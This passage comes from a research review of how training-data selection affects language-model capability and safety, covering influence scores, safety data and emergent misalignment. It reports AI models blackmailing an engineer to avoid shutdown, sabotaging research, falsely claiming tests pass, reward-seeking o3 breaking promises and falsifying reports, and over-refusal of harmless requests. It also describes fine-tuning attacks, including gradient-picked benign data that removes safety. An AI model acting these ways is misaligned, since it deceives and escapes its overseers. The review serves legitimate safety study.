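| Gradient | 62.4 | 0.52 | 9.4 | 1 | 7 | 0.47 |
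| Utility and diversity | 62.0 | 0.62 | 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.28 |
| Highest loss | 61.9 | 0.54 | 8.6 | 3 | 6 | 0.42 |
| LHAS | 61.4 | 0.67 | 3.9 | 4 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Quality rating | 61.1 | 0.57 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.36 |
| Diversity | 59.5 | 0.63 | 4.3 | 6 | 3 | 0.16 |
| Random | 58.2 | 0.61 | 4.8 | 7 | 4 | 0.12 |

In the long run, gradient selection falls from first to last, while random selection rises from last to fourth. The paper bases the long-run ranks on a combined score for final performance, next-stage learning, forgetting and robustness on unfamiliar inputs.

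The myopia gap is the average size of these changes in rank over all K methods, divided by K − 1. It is 0 if the order stays the same, and a complete reversal of seven methods would give 0.57. The ranks in the table give 0.43, a substantial reversal. But the paper's reported gaps for individual methods don't match these ranks. Quality rating is fifth in both rankings and should have a gap of 0, not 0.36. Random selection moves three places and should have a gap of 0.50, not 0.12. The reported values may be averages that include other experiments.

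These numbers are also weak evidence for more basic reasons. The paper describes its model only as "8B-class" and lists "candidate datasets", with alternatives such as "OpenHermes or UltraChat", without saying which it used. It describes its evaluation schedule as the "intended implementation". Nobody could repeat the experiment from this description, and it is unclear exactly what produced the results.

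Even if the numbers are accurate, they provide little evidence about LESS, because the gradient method here mainly favours examples with large gradients, whether or not those gradients point in a useful direction. Its higher scores also leave more room for forgetting, which is measured from the best earlier score. Subtracting forgetting from the current score gives 53.0 for gradient selection and 53.4 for random selection. This comparison is rough because the two measures cover different stages, but it suggests that gradient selection loses its lead without falling far behind.

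LHAS gives extra credit to examples that help on a small validation set covering possible future tasks. The other methods don't have this set, so LHAS may do well because of the broader range of tasks it targets rather than because it measures effects over more steps. To test this, researchers could give every method the same validation set and vary only the number of steps over which the score measures an example's effect.

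### Which differences could a short horizon explain?

A short horizon could help explain why the advantage of LESS shrinks at larger budgets. In the experiments by Nayak and colleagues, training on 500 examples takes about 8 steps, while training on 10,000 takes about 156. A one-step score might predict the result of the short run well but miss much of what happens in the long one. Redundancy would produce the same pattern, because a larger selection has room for more near-copies. The better coverage of a larger random sample would also produce it. LESS with round-robin picking still had the lowest target loss at every budget, but a longer-horizon score might have increased its lead.

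The short horizon probably doesn't explain the weak result on GSM8K. Selection with LESS gave the lowest target loss at the end of training, yet RDS+ gave better test results. A longer-horizon score would be designed to reduce that same target loss further. More likely, the eight target examples represent the test poorly, or a lower loss on them doesn't mean more correct answers.

Gradients can also be too similar to distinguish one target from another. Lee, Han and colleagues found that 50 directions accounted for 87% to 89% of the variation among candidate gradients, and that different mathematical targets produced very similar rankings. When they removed those directions and the average gradient, the accuracy of identifying which of five targets had produced a ranking rose from 56% to 71%. DeGMatch, which uses these adjusted gradients, scored 3.75 points higher than LESS. It takes all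 its gradients from the model before fine-tuning, so none of the gain came from a longer horizon. The adjustment may not account for the whole gain, because DeGMatch first discards problems unrelated to the target.

More accurate scores may not help much once a developer has found the most relevant part of a pool. Nayak and colleagues took the 10% of their pool closest to the target, divided it into ten groups, and trained a model on 500 examples from each. The LESS ranking of these groups still predicted the target loss, but the models performed about equally well on the tests.

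## Can per-example scores detect effects on safety behaviour?

Per-example scores can detect effects on safety behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests or admitting mistakes, if the developer designs them to measure that behaviour. In one study of harmful advice, even simple gradient scores designed this way ranked examples well. Most selection methods, however, score examples only by their effect on a task. Those scores can rank examples accurately for the task without showing how the examples affect safety behaviour.

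### Equal task scores, opposite side effects

Suppose three training examples fix the same bug with the same code. In the first, the assistant adds that it has not run the code. In the second, it falsely says that all the tests pass. In the third, it says nothing about testing. In a simplified model, one parameter controls coding skill and another controls how honestly the assistant reports on its own work. A training step on any of the three examples raises coding skill by 1 unit. A step on the first also raises honesty by 1 unit, and a step on the second lowers it by 1.

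The loss on a target set of plain coding answers depends only on coding skill, and the table uses an assumed drop of 2 per unit of skill. If the target answers often boast of success, each unit of lost honesty also lowers the loss by 1. The last column uses a target set of honesty questions, where each unit of honesty gained lowers the loss by 1.

| Example | Plain coding answers | Boastful coding answers | Honesty questions |
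|---|---|---|---|
| Admits it has not run the code | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Falsely says the tests pass | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Makes no claim | 2 | 2 | 0 |

All three examples score the same with plain coding answers, but the false claim scores highest with boastful ones. The same applies to refusal. The program that secretly copies a partner's messages could score the same on coding questions as a reply that declines to write it but supplies similar code for backing up the user's own phone.

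If b measures some behaviour, one training step on z changes it by about −η ∇b · ∇ℓ(z). The task score determines only how far the step moves the model along the target gradient, so b can rise or fall by any amount unless its gradient is parallel to the target gradient.

The simplest remedy is to add a second target set of honesty questions. Methods such as LESS can reuse their stored gradients to score examples against it. Averaging the two target sets together would be riskier, because a large gain in coding could outweigh a loss of honesty.

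*Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (Zeng, Yang and Yang, 2026) makes the same argument about the average gradients of whole selection methods. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how often the effect occurs or how large it is.

Their experiment can't settle that either, because its numbers conflict with its own definitions. They measure total behavioural drift by dividing the shift in each behaviour by its standard deviation across random seeds, then taking the length of the resulting vector. The total therefore can't be smaller than the size of any single scaled shift. Selecting by quality rating raised refusals of harmless requests from 9.6% to 14.4%, yet the reported total is 0.36. With equal weights on every behaviour, both figures could be right only if the refusal rate had a standard deviation of at least 13 points across seeds, which would put a 4.8-point shift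 well within the variation between seeds.

### Limiting drift outside the target

Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, build a second measurement into the selection. The developer supplies the usual target set and also a reference set of prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Drift is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence on these prompts, a measure of how far the model's probabilities for its responses have moved from the original model's. For a small parameter change Δ,

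drift ≈ ½ Δ · FΔ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly each direction of change affects the responses. Jung and colleagues look for the step that lowers the target loss most without exceeding a drift budget or a maximum length. When both limits apply, the best step points along

−(F + αI)⁻¹ ∇L_target

where the drift budget determines α. The inverse shrinks movement in directions that strongly affect the reference responses. With an unlimited budget, the best direction is just the downhill direction of the target loss, which is the principle behind LESS.

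The method then selects examples whose combined step is close to the best step. Each example's initial score is its alignment with the target minus a penalty for movement in sensitive directions. In the case with boastful target answers, suppose the penalty is ½(c² + 10h²), where c and h are the changes in coding skill and honesty. The example that makes no claim scores highest, at 1.5, but the false claim scores −2.5, which is still higher than the honest admission's −4.5. The penalty is the same whether honesty rises or falls by a given amount, so the method can preserve a model's honesty but does not favour increasing it.

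Jung and colleagues tested the method with OLMo 2 7B models. For programming, they selected 15% of 20,000 examples and measured drift with StereoSet, a test of stereotyped associations. For medicine, they selected 25% of 2,000 exam questions and measured drift with TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and with a test of social bias. The table gives changes from the original model over three seeds.

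| Selection | Programming test | StereoSet | Medical test | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +13.6 ± 0.5 | +0.54 ± 0.52 | +3.3 ± 0.4 | −6.9 ± 2.3 |
| LESS | +11.6 ± 0.3 | +1.00 ± 0.71 | +2.1 ± 0.3 | −6.2 ± 0.5 |
| SAFE-DRIFT | +13.2 ± 0.4 | +0.15 ± 0.66 | +1.5 ± 0.6 | −3.8 ± 1.0 |

The differences on StereoSet and the social bias test are too small to distinguish from variation between seeds. SAFE-DRIFT reduced the loss of truthfulness, but the model also gained less than half as much medical accuracy as it did with random selection. For each point gained on the medical test, it lost about 2.5 points on TruthfulQA, compared with 2.1 for random selection. The model may therefore have drifted less partly because it learned less.

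LESS was no worse for truthfulness than random selection, so choosing examples by their score for a target task doesn't necessarily do more damage than choosing them at random. None of these tests measured refusal, so the results provide little evidence about how models respond to dangerous requests.

The medical task was hard to separate from the reference behaviour. For 77% of the medical candidates, the gradient agreed with the target gradient both in directions that strongly affect the reference responses and in the other directions. The figure was 31% for programming and 8% for emotional-support conversations, where SAFE-DRIFT's selection improved results on both the target and reference tests.

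SAFE-DRIFT estimates drift for a single step, and Jung and colleagues note that this gives no guarantee for a full training run. Its estimates still tracked the drift they measured after fine-tuning, with Spearman correlations across budgets of 0.967 in the medical experiment and 0.670 in the emotional-support experiment. The choice of reference set is probably a bigger limitation, because drift in behaviour that the set doesn't cover can go unnoticed. Some protection may carry over to such behaviour, since performance on the bias test stayed above the original model's even when Jung and colleagues left that test out of the reference set.

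### Filtering out large gradients

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) score each example by the length of its gradient, without using a target set or a reference set. They suspect that large gradients occur where the training answer conflicts with what the model learned in its safety training, and that such examples partly undo that training.

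In each batch, they discard examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the mean, then keep the 20% of the batch whose gradient lengths are closest to the median. They fine-tuned each of three models on general instructions, then mathematics, then medical questions, then reading comprehension. Their main safety measure was the attack success rate, the share of 520 harmful requests that drew a response that an automated classifier judged unsafe. Each table cell gives the attack success rate, then average task accuracy, both averaged over the training stages.

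| Model | All data | Random fifth | Near-median gradients | Smallest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7% / 59.1% | 31.1% / 58.9% | 10.2% / 60.9% | 8.4% / 60.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% / 46.5% | 31.9% / 46.8% | 18.3% / 46.4% | 13.3% / 44.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6% / 54.2% | 11.8% / 55.0% | 6.0% / 58.1% | 3.0% / 56.3% |

Bach and colleagues' filtering cut unsafe responses by more than half in every model, with almost no loss in task accuracy. Keeping the examples with the smallest gradients made the models safer still, but lowered task accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with keeping those with near-median gradients. Keeping the near-median examples also raised TruthfulQA scores by 3 to 4 points over training on all the data. The main drawback was a 51% increase in computation.

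The experiment doesn't show that gradient length detects conflict with safety training. Among the 10,000 general instructions that Bach and colleagues examined, examples with large gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for moderate gradients and 201.7 for small ones. Many were classification tasks or questions with short factual answers. The model normally writes at length, so it gives a one-word answer low probability, which can make the gradient large. Selecting examples by answer length alone might have worked as well, and comparing the two methods would show whether using gradients improves the selection.

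Clipping shortens large gradients but keeps the examples. It lowered Qwen2.5's attack success rate only from 36.7% to 31.2%, so the size of the steps is unlikely to be the whole problem.

The filter may also remove examples that would correct a fault. If a model usually bluffs, it will assign a low probability to a short "I don't know", so that example will produce a large gradient. The filter would probably discard it, although the model needs to learn that response. The safety measures also didn't count refusals of harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect attack success rate of 0%.

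### Choosing safety examples to add

Developers can also protect safety behaviour by adding safety examples to the task data. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores these examples by how much refusal behaviour they would add to what the model already has, and so selects ones that differ from the model's usual responses. Gradient filtering removes examples that differ in this way, but the two methods are compatible because gradient filtering applies to the task data and DataRx applies to a separate pool of safety examples.

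The score comes from the model's hidden states, the numbers that represent a text inside the network. Zhang and colleagues first record these for 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 unsafe answers, and average each group at every layer. The refusal score of a prompt and response is the cosine similarity of their hidden state to the average refusal, minus its similarity to the average unsafe answer, averaged over layers. For each candidate, the method computes

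score = refusal score of the dataset's response − refusal score of the model's own response

and selects the highest-scoring candidates. If the model already refuses the request, the difference is small. Subtracting the model's own response proved useful. In six tests that trained models on the top 100 examples, it gave a lower average attack success rate than ranking by the dataset's response alone.

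In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 task examples. They fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and translation. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the tasks and three collections of harmful requests. BeaverTails and Aegis are public safety datasets. The balanced method takes only refusals of harmful requests and samples evenly across types of harm.

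| Model | Safety data | Task data only | Random | Balanced refusals | DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | BeaverTails | 20.2% | 59.2% | 27.9% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | BeaverTails | 19.1% | 50.1% | 22.7% | 12.3% |
| Mistral 7B | BeaverTails | 78.8% | 88.3% | 71.7% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Aegis | 20.2% | 7.5% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Aegis | 19.1% | 13.8% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Aegis | 78.8% | 37.8% | 32.9% | 30.0% |

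Adding random examples from BeaverTails made every model less safe than training on task data alone, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to noise in the dataset. DataRx selects only from refusals of harmful requests, so much of its lead over random selection may come from that restriction. Balanced selection is a fairer comparison because it has the same restriction. DataRx still beat it in every row, by a wide margin with BeaverTails and a small one with Aegis.

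Task accuracy generally changed by no more than about 2 points, but Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 54.4% to 51.2% with DataRx and BeaverTails. Random examples lowered it slightly more.

The more serious problem is over-refusal. When Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of safety data, models that better resisted harmful requests generally also refused more harmless ones. This is unsurprising because the score measures how strongly a model refuses, not whether it should. The household-bleach example from the first section would be hard to value with this method, because it teaches the model when to answer as well as when to refuse. DataRx also ranks candidates separately, so it could select many examples that fill the same gap.

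### Aiming influence scores at emergent misalignment

The strongest evidence that per-example scores can detect safety effects comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave more broadly. For example, a model trained to give bad career advice may start giving dangerous medical advice. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi et al., 2026) examines which training examples contribute most to this effect.

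They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B for one epoch on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. To measure misalignment, they asked the model 44 questions about personal problems, emergencies and its views on people and AI, and sampled ten answers to each. Another language model rated every answer from 0 to 9, and those below 3 counted as misaligned. The original model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time, but after training about 45% of answers were misaligned.

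Paulo and colleagues measured influence against a target gradient that represents misalignment. To compute it, they weighted each sampled answer's gradient by the difference between the answer's rating and the average rating for that question. Good and bad answers to the same question therefore contributed with opposite signs, which removed much of what they had in common, such as being in English or giving advice. They used two influence scores. The simpler one was the cosine similarity between the target gradient and each training example's gradient, both computed from the fine-tuned model. The other was an approximate classical influence function.

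They then retrained the model on different parts of the data, with 12 runs for each part to average out random variation:

- Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed the misalignment rate.
- Removing the most influential 20% lowered it from about 45% to 40%.
- Removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

A few extreme examples at either end of the ranking could have produced these results. To test the middle, Paulo and colleagues divided the ranking into ten equal slices and trained a separate model on each. The most influential slice produced a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth of the data, and the least influential slice about 20 points lower. More influential slices generally produced more misalignment across the whole range, though the rate did not fall with every step down the ranking.

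The scores also didn't capture how an example's effect depends on the rest of the training data. A model trained only on low-influence examples still became misaligned, yet removing such examples from the full dataset made misalignment worse. Repeating some of the remaining data to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference, so shorter training doesn't explain the increase. One low-influence example recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. A high-influence one tells a job applicant to explain a career break by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. The less harmful advice may moderate what the model learns from the more extreme advice.

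Part of the ranking may reflect how well examples teach the narrow task. A model trained on the least influential 20% also gave bad career advice less often, just under 80% of the time instead of about 95%. But harmfulness alone doesn't explain the ranking. Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with WildGuard, a harmful-text classifier. On a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and much better than the classical influence score did. Filtering by influence still worked slightly better than filtering by WildGuard, so detecting bad advice isn't enough to predict how much misalignment it will cause.

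The rankings also depend on the model. They correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 between random seeds of one model. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering with another model's scores still helped, but usually less than filtering with the model's own.

*Concept Influence* (2026) found similar effects in Qwen2.5 7B when it was trained on datasets of harmful opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and incorrect mathematics. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced misbehaviour for every dataset. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make the model misbehave much more than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the model's score for "evil" behaviour was about 1% after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times as high after training on the selected examples.

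### Wrong target or short horizon?

A coding score that favours the message-copying program fails because it has the wrong target, and a longer horizon would not fix that. To check whether the target is the problem, a developer could keep the scoring method and horizon but replace the coding questions with requests the model should refuse. If the new ranking predicts refusals after retraining, the original horizon was adequate.

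The emergent misalignment experiments come close to this test. When Paulo and colleagues scored examples for their effect on misalignment, accounting for later training steps added little. The cosine score ignores how those steps change an example's effect, yet it worked nearly as well as the classical influence function, which is meant to include those changes. However, they computed the gradients from a model that had already become misaligned. A developer choosing data before training wouldn't have that model, and gradients from the original model might give a worse ranking.

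Per-example scores can fail even when they target the right behaviour. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes an attempt to find the examples responsible for broad changes in behaviour during ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining was generally no better than removing random ones, although the same methods seemed to work for emergent misalignment. Many of the broad behaviours also appeared when the model trained on only a narrow part of the data. This suggests that many different examples teach the same behaviour, so the remaining data can still teach it after some examples are removed, a problem that scoring over a longer horizon would not solve.

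A score for a whole example can also be too coarse. A long and mostly harmless document may contain only one abusive sentence, whose effect could disappear in the document's average gradient. *IF-Guide* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) found that standard influence functions were ineffective at identifying the training records behind toxic language. It developed a version that identifies harmful tokens, so that training can suppress them.

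Developers also need to know which behaviour to look for. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that preference training taught OLMo 2 7B to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Goodfire used probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, to find such changes and trace them to training examples. Retraining the model without the examples the probes flagged significantly reduced the harmful compliance.

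## Which safety examples show their value only after more training or in new situations?

Some safety data does little for a model at first but protects its behaviour in later training. Other data improves behaviour in situations that look nothing like the training examples. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found both effects. A utility score would need a longer horizon to capture the first and a different target set to capture the second. No published study seems to have computed single-step scores for the same safety data, so nobody knows whether the scores would have ranked it wrongly.

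### Choosing safety data with a simulated attack

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models have reason to care which safety examples still work afterward, because a customer's data can undo the model's safety training. *Pharmacist* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that chooses safety examples by how well their effect is expected to survive such fine-tuning.

The method gives every safety example a weight, and its objective has two levels. The inner level trains the model on the weighted examples, which produces the parameters θ*(w). The outer level looks for the weights w that minimise

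f(θ*(w) − α∇h(θ*(w)))

Here h is the loss on a set of harmful examples, so subtracting its gradient simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning with step size α. The function f is the loss on held-out safety examples. The best weights are the ones that leave the model safest after the attack.

Solving this exactly would mean training a model to completion for every change in the weights. Liu and colleagues instead take a single inner step from θ₀, a model that has already trained on the whole pool for 200 steps, and treat a term containing second derivatives as a constant. After these simplifications, the weight of example z rises if

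∇f(θ′) · ∇ℓ(z;θ₀)

is above the weighted average for the other candidates, where θ′ is the model after one step of safety training and one step of attack. This is single-step influence with the target gradient taken just after a simulated attack. The method aims at delayed value, but it looks only two steps ahead.

To test it, Liu and colleagues selected 5,000 of 11,604 examples from BeaverTails and trained Llama 2 7B on them. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples of school mathematics, replacing up to 30% of these with harmful examples. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 unseen malicious requests that the model then answered unsafely. TaskVary, an earlier method, picks the safety examples least similar to the customer's data, so the developer must know that data in advance.

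| Safety data | No harmful examples | 10% harmful | 30% harmful | Average of five mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 57.5 | 62.5 | 65.1 | 62.1 |
| Random | 59.7 | 65.1 | 68.7 | 65.1 |
| TaskVary | 76.0 | 78.2 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Pharmacist | 55.7 | 61.3 | 65.6 | 61.6 |

Pharmacist beat random selection by 3.5 points on average and matched the whole pool with less than half the data, but every model still responded unsafely to most of the requests. Its lead over random selection was 4.0 points with no harmful examples and 3.1 with the most, so the selected data gave no extra resistance to stronger attacks. In a second pool, the lead was 1.2 points with no harmful examples, 6.4 when they made up 20% of the data, and 3.2 at 30%. The tables report one result per condition and no variation between seeds, so it is hard to tell which pattern is real.

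Some of the benefit appeared during safety training, before any attack. The model trained on Pharmacist's selection already had a clearly lower loss on the held-out safety examples than the model trained on random ones. Other results point to a delayed benefit. During the attack, the Pharmacist model's unsafe responses increased more slowly than the random model's, which rose even faster after about 1,500 steps.

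Liu and colleagues compared Pharmacist only with the whole pool, random selection and TaskVary. They did not compare it with the same method at α = 0, which would turn off the simulated attack and leave an ordinary short-horizon score. That score might have chosen much the same examples.

Selecting the data took 3.9 hours and saved 1.7 hours of training per model, so it saves time overall only if a developer trains at least three models on the selected data.

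### Safety text at the end of pretraining

The clearest example of delayed value involves whole collections of text. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued pretraining six copies of a partly pretrained, one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, each on 500 million tokens from a different source. One copy was trained on ordinary web text and another on safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusals, and the same preference training (DPO) for helpfulness.

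After supervised fine-tuning, the copies scored within about a point of one another on refusals, instruction following and general ability. The safety copy refused no more harmful requests than the web copy. Preference training then reduced refusals in both, but by less in the safety copy. The table gives the losses in percentage points, averaged over three seeds. The last row comes from a separate experiment that used reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task instead of preference training.

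| Later training | Test | Web text | Safety text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| DPO | BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO | XSTest, unsafe requests | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| DPO | Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | Average | 16.9 | 6.1 |

The two copies learned the arithmetic task equally well, so weaker learning does not explain why the safety copy kept its refusals. A developer who measured refusals only after supervised fine-tuning would have concluded that the safety text was worthless.

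The benefit depended heavily on timing. Lu and colleagues trained two further copies on safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. In preference training, the copy that got the safety text second lost an average of 20.9 points, and the copy that got it first lost 35.9. The protection also shrank when the 500 million tokens came later in pretraining and so made up a smaller share of the total, falling from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens to 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. Developers who start from a fully pretrained model might therefore see little benefit from the same amount of text.

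The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, and classifier scores showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' responses were. The safety text preserved refusals in general but did not make the model better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

### When the order changes between stages

In Lu and colleagues' experiment, two corpora that looked equal turned out to be unequal. A full rank reversal appears in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026), which uses music and chemistry data instead of safety data. The researchers divided a fixed amount of music data between pretraining and a later stage devoted to music. They measured loss on music right after that stage and again after fine-tuning the model on chemistry.

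Saving all the music data for its own stage gave the lowest loss immediately after that stage. After the chemistry training, however, models that had seen some of the music data during pretraining had the lowest loss. Both plans used the same examples, so the reversal concerns when to train on them rather than which examples are more valuable.

Feng and colleagues explain the result with a two-layer linear network, which learns strong features first and leaves any feature whose strength is exactly zero at zero in later training. If the network has seen no music data in pretraining, it has no features for music alone, so it learns music by altering features that it also uses for other tasks. Chemistry training then overwrites those shared features. Including music in pretraining creates separate music features, which chemistry examples never activate. In the multi-step formula, the chemistry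 batches have no curvature in those directions, so the effect of the music data doesn't fade.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal in data about AI behaviour. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text that included about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems that behaved either well or badly. They then asked the models which of two actions an AI assistant would take in scenarios involving deception, power and shutdown.

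Before post-training, a model without synthetic documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised this to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. But after identical fine-tuning and preference training, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour chose misaligned actions less often than the model without synthetic documents. The model trained on documents about good behaviour kept its advantage. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without synthetic documents.

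The evidence for the swap is weaker than the evidence for the lasting benefit. Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, and the initial difference was only 6 points. On questions for which they had written no documents, the two models chose misaligned actions equally often before post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for later training to target, but they did not test this.

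Other experiments also show that timing affects how well safety data works. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) adds rewritten harmful texts and refusals to pretraining from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. The differences were clearest after the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics. At that point, the model that started receiving safety data at 20% was the safest under ordinary text generation. Earlier starts also meant more safety data, but Sam and colleagues point out that adding more didn't consistently make models safer.

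*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compares models that learned to reflect on the safety of their responses only in post-training with models that also learned this in pretraining. It reports that both groups kept the behaviour under harmless fine-tuning. Under harmful fine-tuning, the behaviour disappeared quickly from the first group but lasted longer in the second. The second group saw more safety data in total, so the early placement may not explain the whole difference. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) places safety data between pretraining and fine-tuning, and finds that the gains remain after fine-tuning on general data alone.

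### Advice that carries over to new situations

Anthropic's work on its Claude models provides the best evidence of value in new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and it can blackmail the engineer over an affair. In the others, the agent can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

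The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this had surprisingly little effect. Results improved when they generated the responses with extra instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, then removed those instructions before training. Finally, they tried examples in which a user faces a dilemma and asks the assistant for advice.

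| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests, and did better on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests had not reduced misalignment on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

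A method that selected text resembling the tests would have preferred the similar dilemmas. A gradient-based score might not have, because the advice examples improved test results more per token. An accurate score might therefore have ranked the advice examples higher, even with the blackmail test as its target set. Kutasov and colleagues didn't compute a gradient-based score.

One per-example score they tried did select examples poorly. Filtering the similar dilemmas with the preference model that Anthropic used to rate Claude's responses gave a worse result than the 15% they got by using a language model to remove bad behaviour. They think the preference model was poorly calibrated for such situations. If so, it misjudged the responses themselves, and a longer horizon would not have corrected that.

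The quality of the responses mattered as much as the choice of situation. To produce the advice data, Claude drafted a response and then rewrote it to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting step, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Two examples with the same request can therefore differ greatly in value, and a score based on the request's topic would miss that difference.

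Training on documents can also improve behavior in new situations. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AI systems lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Models trained on the constitutional documents kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. That advantage was already visible before reinforcement learning began, so the benefit was lasting rather than delayed.

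Even material the model never uses can help. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools to ordinary chat exercises in which users made harmful requests. The tools were useless for those requests, but the model improved faster on the fictional dilemmas, where it acts as an agent with tools.

### A trait that grows during training

Unwanted traits can also build up gradually. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it thinks its grader rewards instead of what its developers or users want. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's responses during reinforcement learning. If the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one act alike, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

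Højmark and colleagues therefore made the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagree. They trained one copy of a model on synthetic documents in which the grader rewards completing tasks at any cost and the leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents with the roles reversed. A large difference in behaviour between the copies means the model follows the grader.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

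| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. On questions of programming style, the grader's influence also grew on average over four versions of the model, though results were mixed on two of the four main tests. Results changed little for conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. This makes it less likely that later versions just absorbed the documents better.

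A developer who scored each training task by its effect on coding ability would have had no warning of reward-seeking. Each task's effect on reward-seeking might also be too small to notice, even if thousands of tasks push the model the same way. Both points are inferences. Højmark and colleagues don't attribute the trait to particular training examples, so it could come from a few exercises that rewarded cheating or from the whole run. If it came from a few exercises, a per-example score for reward-seeking might find them easily.

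### Has a single-step score ever missed delayed value?

Researchers can show that a score misranked examples with delayed value only by computing the score for those same examples and finding the order wrong. The gradients used in the score may already reflect an effect that doesn't yet show in behaviour. Lu and colleagues' two model copies refused equally often after fine-tuning, but a score with refusals as its target set might still have ranked the safety text higher from the start.

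A myopic score might also have chosen the wrong text. Lu and colleagues trained another copy of the model on prose about norms and AI governance, which contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection. A score that mainly rewarded stock refusal phrases could have ranked that prose first. Their corpora would make a good test of such scores, because the later outcomes are already known.

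None of the existing studies compared single-step scores for individual safety examples with those examples' effects on safety after later training. Lu and colleagues, Tice and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues measured outcomes at two stages but did not score individual examples. Liu and colleagues scored examples and measured safety after later training, but did not compare their scores with an ordinary single-step score. Yang and colleagues included gradient selection in their five-stage experiment, but safety data came last, so the experiment could not show whether that data had delayed value. Researchers studying emergent misalignment scored examples for their effect on harmful behaviour, but measured that behaviour directly after training.

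The closest evidence concerns data that damages safety. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by He and others, who searched ordinary instruction data for examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful examples and differed from those of safe ones. Fine-tuning on just 100 of these examples raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones. None of the selected examples contained harmful content, and many were lists or mathematics questions. Gradients can therefore be used to detect a safety effect that a reader would miss, at least when the effect is measured straight after fine-tuning.

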